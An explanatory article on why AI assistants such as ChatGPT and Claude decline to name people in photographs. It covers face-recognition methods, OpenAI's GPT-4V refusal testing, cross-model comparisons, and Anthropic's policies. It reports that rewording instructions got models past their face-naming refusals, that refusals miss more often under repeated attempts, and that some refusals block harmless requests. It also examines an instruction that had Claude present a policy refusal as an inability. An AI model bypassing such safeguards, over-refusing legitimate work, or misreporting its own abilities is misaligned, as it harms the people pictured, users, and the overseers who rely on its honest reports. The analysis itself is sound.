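# Why AI assistants refuse to identify people from their faces

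## How an assistant can put a name to a face

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude accept photographs as well as text. They will usually describe the clothes, setting and expression of a person in a picture, but many decline to say who the person is. Their developers chose this behaviour, and people disagree about why and whether it is a good idea. Some think it is a precaution against fines and lawsuits, some think it protects the person in the picture, and others think it blocks far more than it needs to. Part of the disagreement depends on the technical question of what an assistant does with a face and what it could do without this restriction.

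A user might upload a photograph of a woman standing at a lectern, with a conference banner behind her, and type "Who is this?"

### Recognition from training

The question goes to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Anthropic's developer guide *Vision* describes how Claude first divides the picture into blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. Each block becomes one "visual token", the counterpart of a word or word fragment in a text. A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes 36 blocks across and 36 down, or 1,296 tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, processes these lists together with the typed question, and writes its answer piece by piece. Claude does not receive the picture's metadata, such as the date and place that a phone saves with it.

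Any name the model produces in this sequence comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and not from a lookup. OpenAI first trained GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to predict the next word in documents, using a large amount of text and images from the internet and licensed sources (*GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, 2023). When many web pages put the same name beside the same face, linking the two helps the model predict the caption, so it can learn to recognise faces without anyone intending it to.

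*Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) measured how many captioned pictures of a person CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match, needs to link a name to a face. The researchers added pictures of 100 actors, captioned with their names, to a training set of 2.8 million captioned images, trained the model, and had it choose among 1,000 names. With ten pictures of a person in the training set, the model chose the right name for about two people in three. With one picture, it was right 24.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. When the training set had 400 million images, 25 to 50 pictures of each person were enough for the model to name three people in five.

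Those figures overstate how well the method works in ordinary use. The test used up to 30 photographs of each person and 21 wordings of the prompt, and it counted a success if the most frequent answer was right for at least one wording. It also supplied a list of names that included the correct one, whereas an assistant looking at the woman at the lectern has one photograph and no list.

In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) measured how often CLIP could name a person from a single photograph, again with a list of names to choose from. They used the number of pictures of each person in a standard research collection as a stand-in for that person's exposure on the web. CLIP named 16.0% of the people with one picture and 87.1% of those with 51 or more. So recognition from training works for celebrities but drops off quickly for less famous people. However, it depends more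 on the number of captioned pictures than on fame, so a regional politician or a much-photographed academic could plausibly be recognised too. Private individuals mostly would not be, although Hintersdorf and colleagues tested only actors, partly to avoid intruding on anyone else.

Models also name some famous people less reliably than others. In *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* (2025), the open model LLaVA-NeXT named five of nine Western celebrities and none of the Asian ones. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that another open model, InternVL3.5-14B, named Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four photographs of each, but Cristiano Ronaldo in only one of four. It gave no name for two of the other Ronaldo photographs and answered "Paul Walker", an American actor, for the third. A model with a weak link between face and name can confidently give a wrong name, and the user can't easily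 tell that it is wrong.

A model correctly names fewer of the people on its list when it must also avoid naming strangers. Rubab and colleagues found that CLIP picked the right name for 88.7% of photographs when everyone pictured was on a list of 500 celebrities. They then left half the people off the list and set the system to mistake no more than 1% of these strangers for someone on it. The share of listed people it named correctly fell to 55.5%.

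### Matching against a database

A face search engine, such as Clearview AI or PimEyes, instead reduces the face in the uploaded photograph to a face template, a list of numbers computed so that two pictures of the same person yield similar lists. It then compares this template with a database of templates from other photographs and returns the closest matches, along with the pages they came from.

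Real templates are long (the recognition models that Rubab and colleagues studied produce 512 numbers), but three numbers show the principle. Suppose the woman at the lectern gives the template (0.6, 0.8, 0.0), and the database holds two entries:

- Entry A is (0.0, 0.6, 0.8). Multiplying position by position and adding up gives 0.00 + 0.48 + 0.00 = 0.48.
- Entry B is (0.8, −0.6, 0.0). The same sum gives 0.48 − 0.48 + 0.00 = 0.

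All three lists have length 1 in the geometric sense, so this sum is the cosine similarity of the two lists being compared, which runs from −1 to 1. If the engine's threshold is 0.3, entry A counts as a match and entry B does not. If entry A came from a university's staff page, the engine has found a page with her name on it.

The toy scores are close to real ones. For ArcFace, a widely used recognition model, Rubab and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.49 between pictures of the same person and 0.08 between pictures of different people. The standard deviations were 0.17 and 0.12, wide enough that the choice of threshold matters a great deal. If we assume the scores follow bell curves, a threshold of 0.3 misses about 13% of true matches and wrongly accepts about 3% of strangers. Those error rates may be tolerable when comparing two photographs, but searching a database of a million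 strangers would produce more than 30,000 false matches. Raising the threshold to 0.5 cuts these to a couple of hundred but misses about half of the true matches. An engine's results are therefore better treated as a list of candidates than as an answer.

The recognition network learned to tell faces apart in general, so it works on people who weren't in its training data. Adding someone to the database takes one photograph and one computation, with no retraining. A face search engine can therefore find almost anyone whose picture it has indexed, famous or not, though it can't find people with no indexed photograph. This is also why Clearview AI's scraped database drew the attention of European regulators.

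The two methods can be combined. Rubab and colleagues fitted a linear transformation that converts templates into the format CLIP uses, then matched the converted templates against 500 celebrity names. With the best recognition model, this gave the right name 63.0% of the time without a database of labelled faces. CLIP had learned the names in training, so, like CLIP, the method works only on people who are often named in captions on the web.

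### Searching instead of recognising

An assistant that can call outside tools has a third way to name someone. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison got Claude's chat application to list its tools, which included an image search. Given the photograph of the woman at the lectern, an assistant could read the conference's name off the banner, search for the programme, and find the speakers. It could do this without a database of templates or a link between her face and her name in its weights.

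Much depends on what the search tool accepts. If it accepts only text, it searches using what the model wrote about the picture. If it accepts the photograph itself and returns other pictures of the same face, the assistant is a face search engine that people use through chat.

The best evidence that web search changes what is possible comes from related tasks. *AgentDoxx* (2026) tested whether AI agents with web search could identify the speakers in anonymised interview transcripts, and describes the improvement between a model from April 2025 and one from July 2026 as a qualitative shift. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model, using web search and zoom, located photographs of people at private homes with a median error of 1.09 kilometres. If someone is photographed at their own home, knowing the approximate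 location can help in finding their name.

### Five different requests

A user can ask several questions about a person in a picture, including "Who is this?", and a rule that blocks one doesn't have to block the others.

Identification means saying who an unknown person in an image is, while verification means checking whether two images show the same person or whether someone is who they claim to be, as a phone does when it unlocks. Verification doesn't require knowing the person's name or anything else about them, and general-purpose models are still mediocre at it. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested whether open models could tell if two photographs showed the same person. The best model was right 81.1% of the time on average, compared with 97.3% for a dedicated face recognition model and 50% for guessing. On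 pairs taken 30 years apart, its accuracy fell to 66.0%, while the dedicated model scored 98.3%. Commercial models were not tested because of the licences on the photographs.

Verification becomes identification when one of the two pictures is labeled with a name. A user who suspects that the speaker is a particular professor can upload the professor's portrait and ask whether the two faces match. This is presumably why OpenAI put both kinds of request under "identity" in its 2023 rules for GPT-4V.

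An assistant describes a person when it reports only what is visible, such as a woman in a grey jacket who is speaking and about to smile. It infers traits when it goes further and guesses her age, ethnicity, occupation or temperament. Some of these guesses are based on her appearance and some on nothing in the picture, but none of them identifies her. Models can also infer traits without seeing a face. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* cites a result in which leading models inferred private attributes with 76.4% accuracy from pictures without people.

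Contextual identification means working out who someone is from captions, clothing, place or companions instead of the face, as in the conference banner example. *MultiPriv* (2025), a set of privacy tests for vision-language models, studies a broader version called "identity linkage," which means connecting scattered images, documents and contextual clues to one individual.

Identifying someone from context is hard to tell from face recognition, even for the people running the tests. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) took famous photographs, replaced the public figure's face with a synthetic one, and asked models who was in the picture. Using the rest of the scene, models still named the original person in up to 72.7% of responses, depending on the model. Kimi-K3, a large model whose weights anyone can download, did so in 62.1%. A correct answer about a well-known photograph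 is therefore weak evidence that a model recognised the face, and a rule against recognising faces would leave much of the ability to identify people from context in place.

### Where a developer can stop the answer

A developer can intervene at several points between the upload and the reply. The earliest is before the model sees the image, when software can find the faces and blur or cover them. This prevents the model from recognizing anyone by their face, but it also removes the expression that a blind user might want described, and it leaves the banner legible. *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* attributes the poor answers about people from Microsoft's Phi-3-Vision to a policy of blocking human faces, but does not state at which stage they were blocked.

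After a model has learned from web data, the developer trains it further on examples that answer "Who is this?" with a polite refusal, as OpenAI did with GPT-4V. This refusal training changes what the model writes, but the link between face and name may well survive in the weights.

System instructions are text that the developer places ahead of every conversation. The developer can change them quickly, but they apply only where the developer inserts them. Willison (2024) drew attention to one in Claude's application that told the model to respond as if it were "completely face blind". Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to these texts do not apply to the programming interface through which other companies use Claude. The version in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, has no passage on faces. It lists an "image reminder" among the messages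 that Anthropic may send the model mid-conversation when a classifier fires or another condition is met. Anthropic publishes only one version of each current prompt, which is used for some chats without web search, so the missing passage is weak evidence about the instructions in use elsewhere.

An output filter is a separate program that checks the reply before the user sees it. Filters suit content that is objectionable in itself, but a name is harmless in most replies, so the filter would have to establish whether the name came from a face, a caption or the user. Search makes this harder because the assistant may reveal the person's identity in a query that the user never sees. *AgentDoxx* recommends checking both the search record and the final answer, because a fix at one stage can hide exposure at the other.

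The last safeguard is the usage policy, the developer's rules on what customers may do with its models. It can forbid a use that the model would carry out, and it gives the developer grounds to close an account, but it doesn't block replies itself. When someone runs a copy of an open-weight model on their own machine, the developer's instructions and filters no longer apply, which leaves the effects of refusal training as the main technical barrier.

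### "Cannot" and "will not"

A model's reply does not always show whether it failed to recognize a face or refused to name it. *FaceXBench* (2025) showed models a photograph of the actress Alison Brie with four names to choose from. Two open models picked the wrong actress, while OpenAI's GPT-4o replied, "I don't know who this person is." GPT-4o may not have recognized her, or it may have been trained to refuse and given this reply as a result.

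Developers have blurred the difference between an assistant that can't identify people and one that won't. The instruction that Willison found had Claude present a rule as an inability. Anthropic's developer guide still combines the two, saying that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so". In *Contextual identity laundering*, an informal test of Claude Opus 4.6, the assistant attributed its refusals sometimes to policy and sometimes to a lack of ability, so a model's account of its own refusal is poor evidence of which is true.

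Tests on models that do answer provide better evidence. Bao and colleagues used a public figure in their edited photographs only if Kimi-K3 could identify the person from a portrait with no surrounding scene, so at least one recent model can name some people from a portrait alone. A model's failure to recognise someone is weaker evidence. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) counts a model as recognising someone only if it accepts the right name and rejects three wrong ones, but cautions that failing this test does not show that the model lacks the knowledge.

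The banner is legible whoever the woman at the lectern is. If she has few captioned pictures online, the model probably could not have named her from her face, so the refusal withholds little more than a possible wrong guess. But if she is a head of government, the refusal withholds a name the model could very likely have given.

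## What OpenAI decided when it launched GPT-4V

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022 and announced GPT-4's ability to read images in March 2023, but that spring it released only the text version to the public. A small group of testers got the image version first. Over the next six months, OpenAI had to decide what the model should do when someone uploaded a photo of a person and asked who it was. The rule it launched with in September was stricter than one it had been considering in July.

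### The six months before launch

The first outside partner was Be My Eyes, a company whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers. It used GPT-4V to build Be My AI, which describes the photographs its users take. According to OpenAI, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the tool between March and early August. By September the group had grown to 16,000 people, who asked for about 25,000 descriptions a day. OpenAI also gave more than a thousand other testers access to the model for three months. It sampled their requests in July and August, partly to see how they used the model to identify people.

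In May, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. One of the suggested questions was whether vision-language models should identify people's "gender, race, emotion, and identity/name" from images. The programme covered only rules "within the bounds defined by the law", so OpenAI apparently thought the law left it some choice about faces. The teams had until 20 October to publish their reports, but OpenAI launched the feature on 25 September, so the public's answers came too late to have much effect on the launch rules.

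Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had access to the same image tool and moved faster. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat Tests Image Recognition & Visual Search* (2023) reported that in June Microsoft was testing image recognition in its Bing chatbot on 5% of searches. By 19 July anyone could upload a picture, and some early users got the message "privacy blur hides faces from Bing chat."

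Be My AI's testers lost access to information about faces at around the same time. In July 2023, The New York Times reported the experience of Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, who had been using the tool to tell shampoo from shower gel in hotel bathrooms and to ask questions about pictures on social media. Then the app stopped giving him information about people's faces, with a notice that it had obscured them for privacy. Microsoft told the paper that it was working closely with OpenAI, but would not share technical details of how it blurred faces itself.

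By September, OpenAI was designing safeguards less crude than blurring, which would let Be My AI describe faces without identifying anyone. Such safeguards are harder to train and check because the model has access to the whole face and must still not reveal whose it is.

The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the matter, reported that OpenAI was also racing to release its image features before Google released Gemini, a competing model. A rule against naming anyone is quicker to implement than one that separates public figures from private people, so the race may help explain why the launch rule was so broad, though OpenAI has not given this as a reason.

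### What the company told the New York Times

The July article is the best account of what the model could do before OpenAI restricted it. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said the model could mainly identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognised Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, but not its other employees. She contrasted it with Clearview AI and PimEyes, which search the internet for faces much more thoroughly. Her account fits the tests of CLIP, which was much better at naming people who appeared in many captioned pictures.

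Agarwal also told the New York Times that the model might make up a name for someone "on the threshold of being famous", or mistake one well-known technology executive for another. The people most at risk of being misidentified are therefore those who appear only a little in the model's training data, such as a local politician or a minor actor. A refusal protects them from being misidentified as well as from being recognized.

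Agarwal said OpenAI was considering the approach Google already used in its celebrity recognition tool, which named famous people unless they opted out. The system card published in September does not mention an opt-out, and the launch version refused to name anyone, including famous people.

The article also warned that releasing the feature could cause legal trouble in places such as Illinois and Europe, where companies need people's consent to use their biometric information. The reporter made this point herself and did not attribute it to anyone at OpenAI, but other outlets misreported it as the company's view. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reported that OpenAI itself "says" it was holding back because of possible legal issues. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator withholds latest AI over fears it’s too powerful* also presented the concern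 as OpenAI's.

The next paragraph of the article begins "Additionally, OpenAI worried", which makes it sound as if the legal risk had also been one of OpenAI's worries. Perhaps it was, and the reporter was paraphrasing a conversation. But the article as printed is evidence that a well-informed journalist saw a legal risk in 2023, not that OpenAI held the feature back because of one.

Another explanation in the same passage is that naming strangers would have gone beyond what American technology companies generally considered acceptable. The large companies had been cautious about this for years. *We need to talk about facial recognition*, an Understanding AI commentary from the week of the launch, quotes what Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said about face recognition in 2011: "We built that technology, and we withheld it." Facebook shut down its face recognition feature in 2021. A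 company that launched a face-naming chatbot in 2023 would have stood out among its peers even if no regulator had objected.

### How OpenAI tested the refusals

OpenAI tested whether the model would identify people in four groups that it called celebrities, public servants and politicians, semi-private individuals, and private individuals. The photographs of public figures came from two public collections of celebrity photographs, CelebA and Celebrity Faces in the Wild, and a set of pictures of members of Congress from a study of gender bias in image recognition. The photographs of semi-private and private individuals were of employees.

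OpenAI reported that it could get GPT-4V to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people from their faces, and that it could "steer" the model's accuracy to 0%.

The first figure is the share of replies that were refusals. The second is the share of questions that the model answered correctly. OpenAI's accuracy tests gave the model five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. A score of zero therefore means that the model was not choosing names, and doesn't show whether it knew them. An appendix to the system card covers the model's underlying ability separately, with charts of how well it matched people to a reference picture and how well it named prominent celebrities and politicians from a single image.

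The two results also overlap. If OpenAI used the same questions for both, a model that refused 98% of them could not have scored above 2% for accuracy, however many faces it could recognize. The accuracy score of zero adds only that the model rarely or never gave the right name when it didn't refuse.

The single refusal rate for all four groups also hides a difference in difficulty. If Agarwal was right that the model didn't recognise OpenAI's staff, it was harder to stop it from naming a senator or a film star it did know. Suppose half the test pictures showed employees and the model refused every one of those. An overall refusal rate of 98% would then mean 96% for public figures, and so a failure rate of 4% rather than 2%. OpenAI did not publish the rates for each group.

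A 2% miss rate also looks different at the scale of a popular product. Take another hypothetical, in which users make one million requests to identify someone and the model fails to refuse exactly 2% of them:

- It refuses 980,000 requests and gives some other reply to 20,000.
- Those 20,000 replies could contain a right name, a wrong name or just a description of the person.
- If OpenAI rounded its accuracy figure to the nearest whole percent, "0%" could stand for anything below 0.5%, so up to 5,000 of the replies could name the right person.

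OpenAI reported a refusal rate of more than 98%, so 20,000 is the upper end if real requests resemble the test. They may not, because someone who gets a refusal can reword the question and try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 9.6% of the time. The attempts wouldn't be independent, since a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the next, but a determined user can also look for the wordings that work best. The published result does not show how often the model refused people who were trying to get around the rule.

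OpenAI ran the identification test itself and did not publish the number of photographs or the wording of the questions. It also left out the false-refusal rate, which is how often the model refuses a harmless request because a person is in the picture. A model that refused to discuss any image with a face in it would score 100% on OpenAI's measure, even though it would be useless for family photographs.

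OpenAI knew that this mattered. Its launch announcement, *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), said that users valued being able to discuss images with people in the background, such as someone on a TV screen when the user was asking about remote control settings. If users made ten million harmless requests of this kind and the model wrongly refused 1% of them, that would be 100,000 needless refusals, five times the number of misses in the example above. The 1% is invented, and without the real figure, nobody outside OpenAI could work out how many needless refusals came with the 98%.

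### What the model refused, and why

The system card lists three kinds of request about people that GPT-4V refused:

- **Identity.** The user uploads a picture of a person and asks who it is, or uploads two pictures and asks whether they show the same person.
- **Sensitive traits.** The user asks about someone's age or race, for example.
- **Ungrounded inferences.** The user asks for a conclusion that the picture can't support, such as what job a woman has or which of two people is more dangerous.

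The identity rule covered verification as well as identification, and it applied to famous people too. Understanding AI confirmed both points in the week of the launch.

OpenAI found that the model recognised gender, race and age about equally well across demographic groups. But it argued that even a tool that was equally accurate for every group could do unequal harm depending on where people used it, so it added the second rule, under which the model refuses "most instances" of requests to identify these traits.

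The third rule came from tests by outside experts. When they asked an early version for advice for a woman in a picture, it talked about her weight. OpenAI trained the launch version on examples from those tests, and in its internal evaluation the model refused every request for an ungrounded inference. OpenAI called this "a conservative approach" and hoped to relax it for low-risk questions.

OpenAI also wanted refusals to be short. If a user asked for someone's personality type, the model was supposed to answer, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Among refusals to make ungrounded inferences like this one, training raised the share that met OpenAI's standard for brevity from 7.5% to 50%. OpenAI published no such figure for identity requests, but the same reply to "Who is this?" would not have told users whether the model could name the person.

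OpenAI gave several reasons for restricting what the model said about people. In its list of tests, it put person identification under privacy, and the tests on race, gender and age under harms of representation and quality of service. In the launch announcement, which does not mention the law, it said it had limited statements about people because ChatGPT "is not always accurate" and because such systems should respect people's privacy.

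The system card mentions the law once, in response to blind testers who had asked to know what the people around them looked like. OpenAI replied that analysing faces carried risks, including "privacy considerations and the laws that govern them" and harmful bias. It didn't name a statute or a country. Unlike the sentence in the New York Times, this is OpenAI's own statement, so the law was at least part of its published reasoning about faces. It is hard to judge how large a part, because a company worried about lawsuits has little reason to say so in a public document.

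The reasons also don't all support the same rule. Inaccuracy is a good argument for refusing to name someone who is barely famous, but a weak one for refusing to name a president, whom the model would usually get right. That argument also weakens as models improve. Privacy is a strong reason not to name a stranger photographed on a train, but much less of a reason not to name a senator giving a speech. To justify refusing everyone, OpenAI would have needed a further argument. It could have argued that the model could not reliably tell the senator from the stranger, or that any list of exceptions would be hard to defend, but the system card makes neither argument.

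### Should a model name Alan Turing?

OpenAI presented the launch rules as provisional. At the end of the system card, it described its refusals related to people as "fairly broad but imperfect" and asked for the public's views on whether models should identify public figures such as Alan Turing from their images, whether they should infer gender, race or emotions, and whether people with impaired vision should get special consideration.

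Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, is in some ways an easy case. He died in 1954, so nobody can use his name to stalk him, and his portrait appears in textbooks and on a British banknote. If a model shouldn't name Turing, it is hard to think of anyone it should name. But a model that does name him needs a way to decide who else counts as a public figure, and it has to decide after it has recognised the face.

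OpenAI had asked about faces in its May grant programme, but the programme did not lead to a public answer. OpenAI's follow-up, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024), drew general lessons from the ten teams' work, none of which settles whether a model may name someone from a picture. Public opinion often changed from one day to the next, for example, and people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. One team found that every session included a small group who thought it was wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason.

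OpenAI later set a clearer rule for voices. According to ConductAtlas' *Speaker Identification Refusal Mitigation*, a record of the terms in GPT-4o's system card, OpenAI trained that model, which accepts speech, to refuse to identify private individuals or celebrities from their voice alone. It also trained the model to keep attributing famous quotations to the people who said them, so the model could connect the Gettysburg Address with Abraham Lincoln no matter who read it aloud. If the same rule were applied to pictures, a model could name Turing from a caption but not from his face.

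A statement from April 2025, however, suggests that OpenAI may have narrowed its rule, which covered everyone in 2023. Users had discovered that the company's newer models were good at working out where a photograph was taken, and the news site TechCrunch asked OpenAI about the privacy risk. OpenAI replied that it had added safeguards to stop the model from "identifying private individuals in images", as quoted in PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025). This wording leaves room for a model that names public figures, but OpenAI was answering a question about locations, and a model with safeguards for private individuals could still refuse to name Turing.

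## What the main assistants do with faces now

In 2023 OpenAI asked the public whether a model should name Alan Turing from his portrait. Developers have since taken different approaches. Anthropic tells its customers that Claude doesn't name people in images, and Amazon Web Services' *Image understanding limitations* gives the same rule for Amazon's Nova models. OpenAI's models have also refused to name people, but the privacy section of its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, doesn't mention faces. Models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba named Barack Obama in a small informal test in July 2025.

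A developer's written rule and its model's replies are separate pieces of evidence, and they often date from different years.

| Developer | Written rule on naming people | Date of rule | Observed behaviour | Date observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4V refused for everyone; the Model Spec's privacy section has no rule on faces | September 2023; October 2025 | GPT-4.1 refused on all four test images | July 2025 |
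| Anthropic | Claude does not name people in images | November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 named nobody; Claude Opus 4.6 also gave refusals in a separate informal test | July 2025; 2026 |
| Amazon | Nova does not name people in images, documents or videos | June 2026 | Unclear | – |
| Google | Unclear | – | Gemini 2.5 Flash named all seven public figures | July 2025 |
| Meta | Unclear | – | Llama 4 Scout named three of the seven | July 2025 |
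| Mistral | Unclear | – | Mistral Small 3.2 named two of the seven | July 2025 |
| Alibaba | Unclear | – | Qwen 2.5-VL named three of the seven | July 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | Unclear | – | Kimi-K3 named public figures from a portrait alone | 2026 |
| xAI | Unclear | – | Unclear | – |

A developer may have a rule about identifying faces even if it is unclear what the rule is. For example, Google could have trained Gemini to name politicians but never strangers, and someone who tested it only with a picture of Obama would not discover that rule.

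### Six models and four images

The July 2025 test was run by a data scientist who wanted software to tag pictures with the people in them. He first uploaded a photograph of Obama from the 2008 presidential campaign to three chat applications and asked who it was. Gemini named Obama, but ChatGPT and Claude didn't.

He then sent four images to six models through their programming interfaces, with an instruction to list every notable person from left to right:

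- the photograph of Obama
- his own profile picture
- a photograph of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, walking in Prague with his wife, Priscilla Chan
- a poster for the film *The Fantastic Four: First Steps*, with its four lead actors in costume

GPT-4.1 refused all four times. Claude Sonnet 4 described what it could see and gave the film's title, but named nobody. The other four models readily named Obama.

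They did worse on the harder pictures. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash named all seven public figures in the right order. Llama 4 Scout named Zuckerberg and Chan but swapped them, and its guesses for the poster came mostly from the cast of an older Fantastic Four film. Qwen 2.5-VL got the couple right but named the characters on the poster instead of the actors. Mistral Small 3.2 recognised Zuckerberg but mistook Chan for Sheryl Sandberg, a former Meta executive, and gave five wrong names for the four actors.

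Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI had warned of this kind of mix-up in 2023. Sandberg looks nothing like Chan, but she appears in many photographs with Zuckerberg. The model may have recognised him and guessed that the woman with him was Sandberg.

Gemini could also have named all four actors on the poster without recognising their faces, so its success is weaker evidence of face recognition than it seems. The poster was probably not in Gemini's training data, which ended before the poster came out in April 2025. But the studio had announced the cast about a year before the test. If the training data included the cast list, Gemini could have used the costumes to match each actor to a character.

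None of the six models named the tester himself, probably because they didn't recognise him, since recognition drops sharply for people with few captioned pictures. But the instruction covered only notable people, so a model that recognised him and classed him as obscure would also have left him unnamed. The test therefore doesn't show whether any of these models, including the permissive ones, would refuse to name a private person they recognised.

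By changing his instructions, the tester also got GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 to name Obama and other public figures, so these models had been declining to give names they could produce.

This was a small test of models that their makers have since replaced. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-4.1 left ChatGPT in February 2026 but remained available to developers. The sample code in Anthropic's guide now uses Claude Opus 5.5. No known study has repeated the comparison with 2026 models. The scattered evidence from 2026 fits the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 still refused, while Kimi-K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could name the public figures in Bao and colleagues' experiment from a plain portrait. This evidence does not show whether Gemini still names people as freely as it did, or whether OpenAI's newest models still refuse.

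### OpenAI's rule after GPT-4V

OpenAI's later statements don't set out one clear rule. Its rules for faces in GPT-4V and voices in GPT-4o covered everyone, but its April 2025 statement mentioned only private individuals. Three months later, GPT-4.1 wouldn't name a former president. If OpenAI had decided by then to let its models name public figures, it had not applied that decision to GPT-4.1.

Under the privacy section of the current Model Spec, the model should turn down anyone who asks for a person's private or sensitive details, including details that are already online. What counts as private depends partly on context. For public figures, the model should be able to give information that is "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure."

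OpenAI illustrates the section with four requests for people's contact details. The model should give out the office phone number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal one. It should list estate agents in a Texas town, and it should not compile the home addresses and social security numbers of a company's staff. The section doesn't mention faces, photographs or the question "Who is this?"

If the text is applied to pictures anyway, it would probably favour naming Obama. His name is public information, and attaching it to a campaign photograph seems unlikely to harm anyone. The section also treats needless refusal as a fault. In one of its examples of a bad reply, the model won't give the mayor's office number because it "can't share private information about people, even if they're public figures".

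The analogy is limited because the user who wants the mayor's number already knows who the mayor is, while someone who uploads a face is asking the model to identify the person first. The privacy section gives no clear answer for the woman at the lectern. Her name is public in that setting because it is on the conference programme, but she is not a public figure in the way a mayor is.

The Model Spec also says the model should comply if a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for the names and phone numbers as a spreadsheet, because the user already has the information. By the same reasoning, a model could read out a name printed under a photograph. That reasoning doesn't cover naming an uncaptioned face, which would give the user information they didn't have.

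Something other than the wording of the privacy section must therefore explain the refusals. OpenAI says the public version of the Model Spec may leave out details, and it allows for more detailed policies that set rules for its models, so it could have a rule about faces that it hasn't published there. GPT-4.1 might also refuse because of training methods that OpenAI developed for GPT-4V. The refusal could also have been a mistake by OpenAI's own standards. In March 2026 OpenAI described the Model Spec as a target for its models, not a claim that they already behave that way.

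The omission fits poorly with a promise in the same document. For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI promises people "transparency into the important rules and reasons" behind its models' behaviour, and says it provides this mainly through the Model Spec. A rule that stops a model from naming a former president seems important enough to be included there.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least twice since October 2025. According to OpenAI's release notes, the December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18, and the August 2026 revision dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and outdated guidance. Neither summary mentions privacy or faces, although both refer to minor edits without listing them.

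### What Anthropic forbids and what Claude refuses

Anthropic's written rule is much easier to find. Its developer guide states that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so", and refers readers to the company's usage policy, which contains a different rule.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to target or track people without their consent, including by monitoring their location, biometrics, movements or online activity. It gives facial recognition as an example. It exempts analysis or tracking that people have agreed to, such as bank account fraud checks or consumer apps that users have opted in to. Journalism and content moderation are also exempt, as long as they don't serve one of the forbidden purposes.

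Whether a customer breaks this policy depends on consent and purpose. The refusal in the developer guide depends on neither, so the two rules come apart in ordinary cases:

| Request | Usage policy | Refusal in the developer guide |
|---|---|---|
| A man uploads a photo of a stranger from his train so that he can follow her | Forbidden | Applies |
| A woman uploads her own portrait to see whether Claude knows her | Allowed, since she consents | Applies |
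| A reporter asks which senator is in a picture of a rally | Probably allowed as journalism | Applies |
| A student asks who is in a portrait of Alan Turing | Nothing in it clearly forbids this | Applies |
| A shop asks Claude to follow one unnamed customer through a week of camera stills | Forbidden | Does not apply, since nobody asks for a name |

The refusal is broader than the policy in the middle three cases and narrower in the last, because the shop can track its customer by her coat without learning her name. Claude might well refuse the shop's request on other grounds, but the sentence about naming people doesn't cover it.

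The policy may forbid much more of what Claude refuses, depending on how its separate section on privacy is read. That section forbids customers to misuse or collect private information "without permission", and lists biometric data and facial recognition among its examples. The exemption for journalism is in the section on surveillance and doesn't apply to this one. If matching a senator's face to her name counts as collecting her biometric data, the reporter would need her permission. Even then, the woman with her own portrait wouldn't break the policy, because she doesn't need anyone else's permission, but Claude is still supposed to turn her down.

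Anthropic doesn't explain the difference in either text. One plausible reason is that the two rules apply at different times. The company can enforce its policy after the fact by looking at how a customer uses Claude, then warning the customer or closing the account. Claude has to answer within seconds, with only a photograph and perhaps a sentence of explanation. It can't check whether the person in the picture consented, and the man on the train can claim that the stranger is his sister. If Claude refuses regardless of consent, users at least can't get around the refusal by lying about consent.

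This reason doesn't explain why the refusal has to cover Turing, or why no customer can get an exception. Anthropic offers "adjusted safeguards" to some customers whose legitimate work it would otherwise block, and the two programmes it names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences. It could in principle check a museum or a photo archive in the same way, but it names no such programme for faces. It may also agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. The clause allowing this doesn't mention faces or specify whether Claude's refusals would change too.

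Anthropic writes that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", so the woman with her own portrait need not worry about her account when Claude refuses her request. But the policy also forbids users to bypass Claude's guardrails intentionally without authorisation. If she rewords her request to get past the refusal, she may break the policy, even though it allows what she is asking for.

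Anthropic wrote its rule on facial recognition with surveillance in mind, which helps explain the mismatch. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) took effect on 15 September 2023, ten days before OpenAI launched GPT-4V and about half a year before Anthropic released a Claude that could read images. The policy prohibited businesses from gathering information on people "in order to track, target or report on their identity", and gave facial recognition and predictive policing as examples. The words "report on their identity" could cover simply naming someone, but they appeared under a heading about covert tracking.

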